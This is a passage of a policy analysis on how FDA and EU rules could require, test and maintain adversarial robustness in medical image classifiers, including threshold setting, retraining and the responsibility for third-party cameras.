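A regulator could instead set a pass mark, such as 80% sensitivity under a named attack at ε = 4/255. Inspectors could check it easily, and hospitals could use it to compare products. But a classifier that labelled every patient ill would pass with 100% sensitivity, so the rule would also need a minimum specificity.

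Choosing one perturbation budget (ε) that suits every device is hard. A perturbation with the same ε can be invisible in a phone photograph but visible in a CT scan once a radiologist adjusts the contrast, and no small ε covers a patch on a camera lens.

A pass mark would also become outdated as attacks improved. AutoAttack lowered the published robustness figures of nearly every classifier its developers tested, so an unchanged device could pass one year and fail the next. Developers who tuned their products to a single named attack might produce gradient masking instead of real robustness.

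The most serious objection to requiring a minimum robustness score is that it could harm ordinary patients, because adversarial training can lower accuracy on unaltered images. That tradeoff would be a poor one for a classifier that receives digitally signed scans if a radiologist checks every result. It might be worthwhile for a retinal screening device if patients go home on the basis of its result without a second opinion.

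These are good arguments against one threshold for all devices, but they do not justify leaving robustness unmeasured. A regulator could require each manufacturer to set its own threshold before testing, justify it based on the device's likely attackers and clinical role, and publish the test results. The FDA's draft AI guidance already recommends that manufacturers set success criteria in advance for clinical studies.

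### Retrained and patched models

In the United States, a manufacturer that retrains an authorised classifier may need to submit a new application. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr's summary of the FDA's August 2025 final guidance, the manufacturer does not need one for changes covered by a predetermined change control plan that the agency has authorised. The plan describes future changes and how the manufacturer will test them. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* adds that a device that went through full premarket approval must remain safe and effective. A manufacturer could commit in its plan to repeating the attack test after each retraining and withholding any version that does worse.

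Without such a commitment, retraining could weaken a classifier unnoticed. In its cybersecurity guidance, the FDA cites algorithm changes that don't alter the architecture, software structure or connectivity as an example of changes unlikely to affect cybersecurity, and it asks for less documentation of such changes. This is a poor assumption for neural networks. Mouton and colleagues' ordinary and adversarially trained networks differed only in their parameters, which retraining changes, yet only the adversarially trained ones withstood AutoAttack to any extent. The agency also says it will consider known security concerns for any type of change, so a reviewer could still ask for a new test.

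Section 524B's patching duty is also difficult to apply. A patch can remove an ordinary software bug, but retraining usually only reduces an adversarial weakness and may lower accuracy. When a manufacturer cannot fully fix a marketed device by changing its design, the FDA recommends considering compensating controls. For an image classifier, one control could be checking the scanner's digital signature.

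The EU's transition rules could discourage manufacturers from improving older products. A manufacturer that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before 2 August 2028 can keep selling that model without meeting the new high-risk duties, as long as the design stays the same. A significant design change after that date triggers full compliance, as Cuatrecasas explains. If authorities treated adversarial training as a significant change, a manufacturer could avoid a new assessment by leaving a fragile classifier unchanged. Systems already assessed under the Act do not need a new assessment for changes that the provider planned and documented at the first one.

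### Weak points in another company's equipment

The maker of a classifier also needs to consider the camera or server that supplies its images. Section 524B covers "related systems", which the FDA interprets to include equipment under the manufacturer's control, such as update servers, and connections to hospital networks. It is less clear whether the term covers a camera that a clinic buys separately, but the guidance advises manufacturers to assess the whole system their device will operate in. Mitra and colleagues suggest that manufacturers look up known flaws in compatible cameras, then either add safeguards or tell customers which models to avoid.

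Responsibility can be divided among several parties, as with the retinal products whose camera comes with a Windows 7 computer. The classifier's manufacturer cannot patch that computer, but it can stop supporting the camera or warn clinics about it. The camera's manufacturer is responsible for its own product, although section 524B may never have applied to a camera authorised before March 2023. The clinic decides whether to keep using the camera.

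The FDA calls cybersecurity a shared responsibility and allows manufacturers to transfer some risk to users. Manufacturers should do so only after assessing and communicating all the relevant information, and should consider whether the user can manage the risk. For example, a warning deep in a manual would be a poor way to transfer risk to a small clinic with no IT staff.

European law divides responsibility in a similar way. The Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to state the minimum hardware, network and security conditions for running their software. The AI Act requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of components it integrates, but this requirement may not cover a camera the clinic chose itself. A robustness report that named the cameras and servers used in the test would at least let the clinic check whether its own equipment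 was included.
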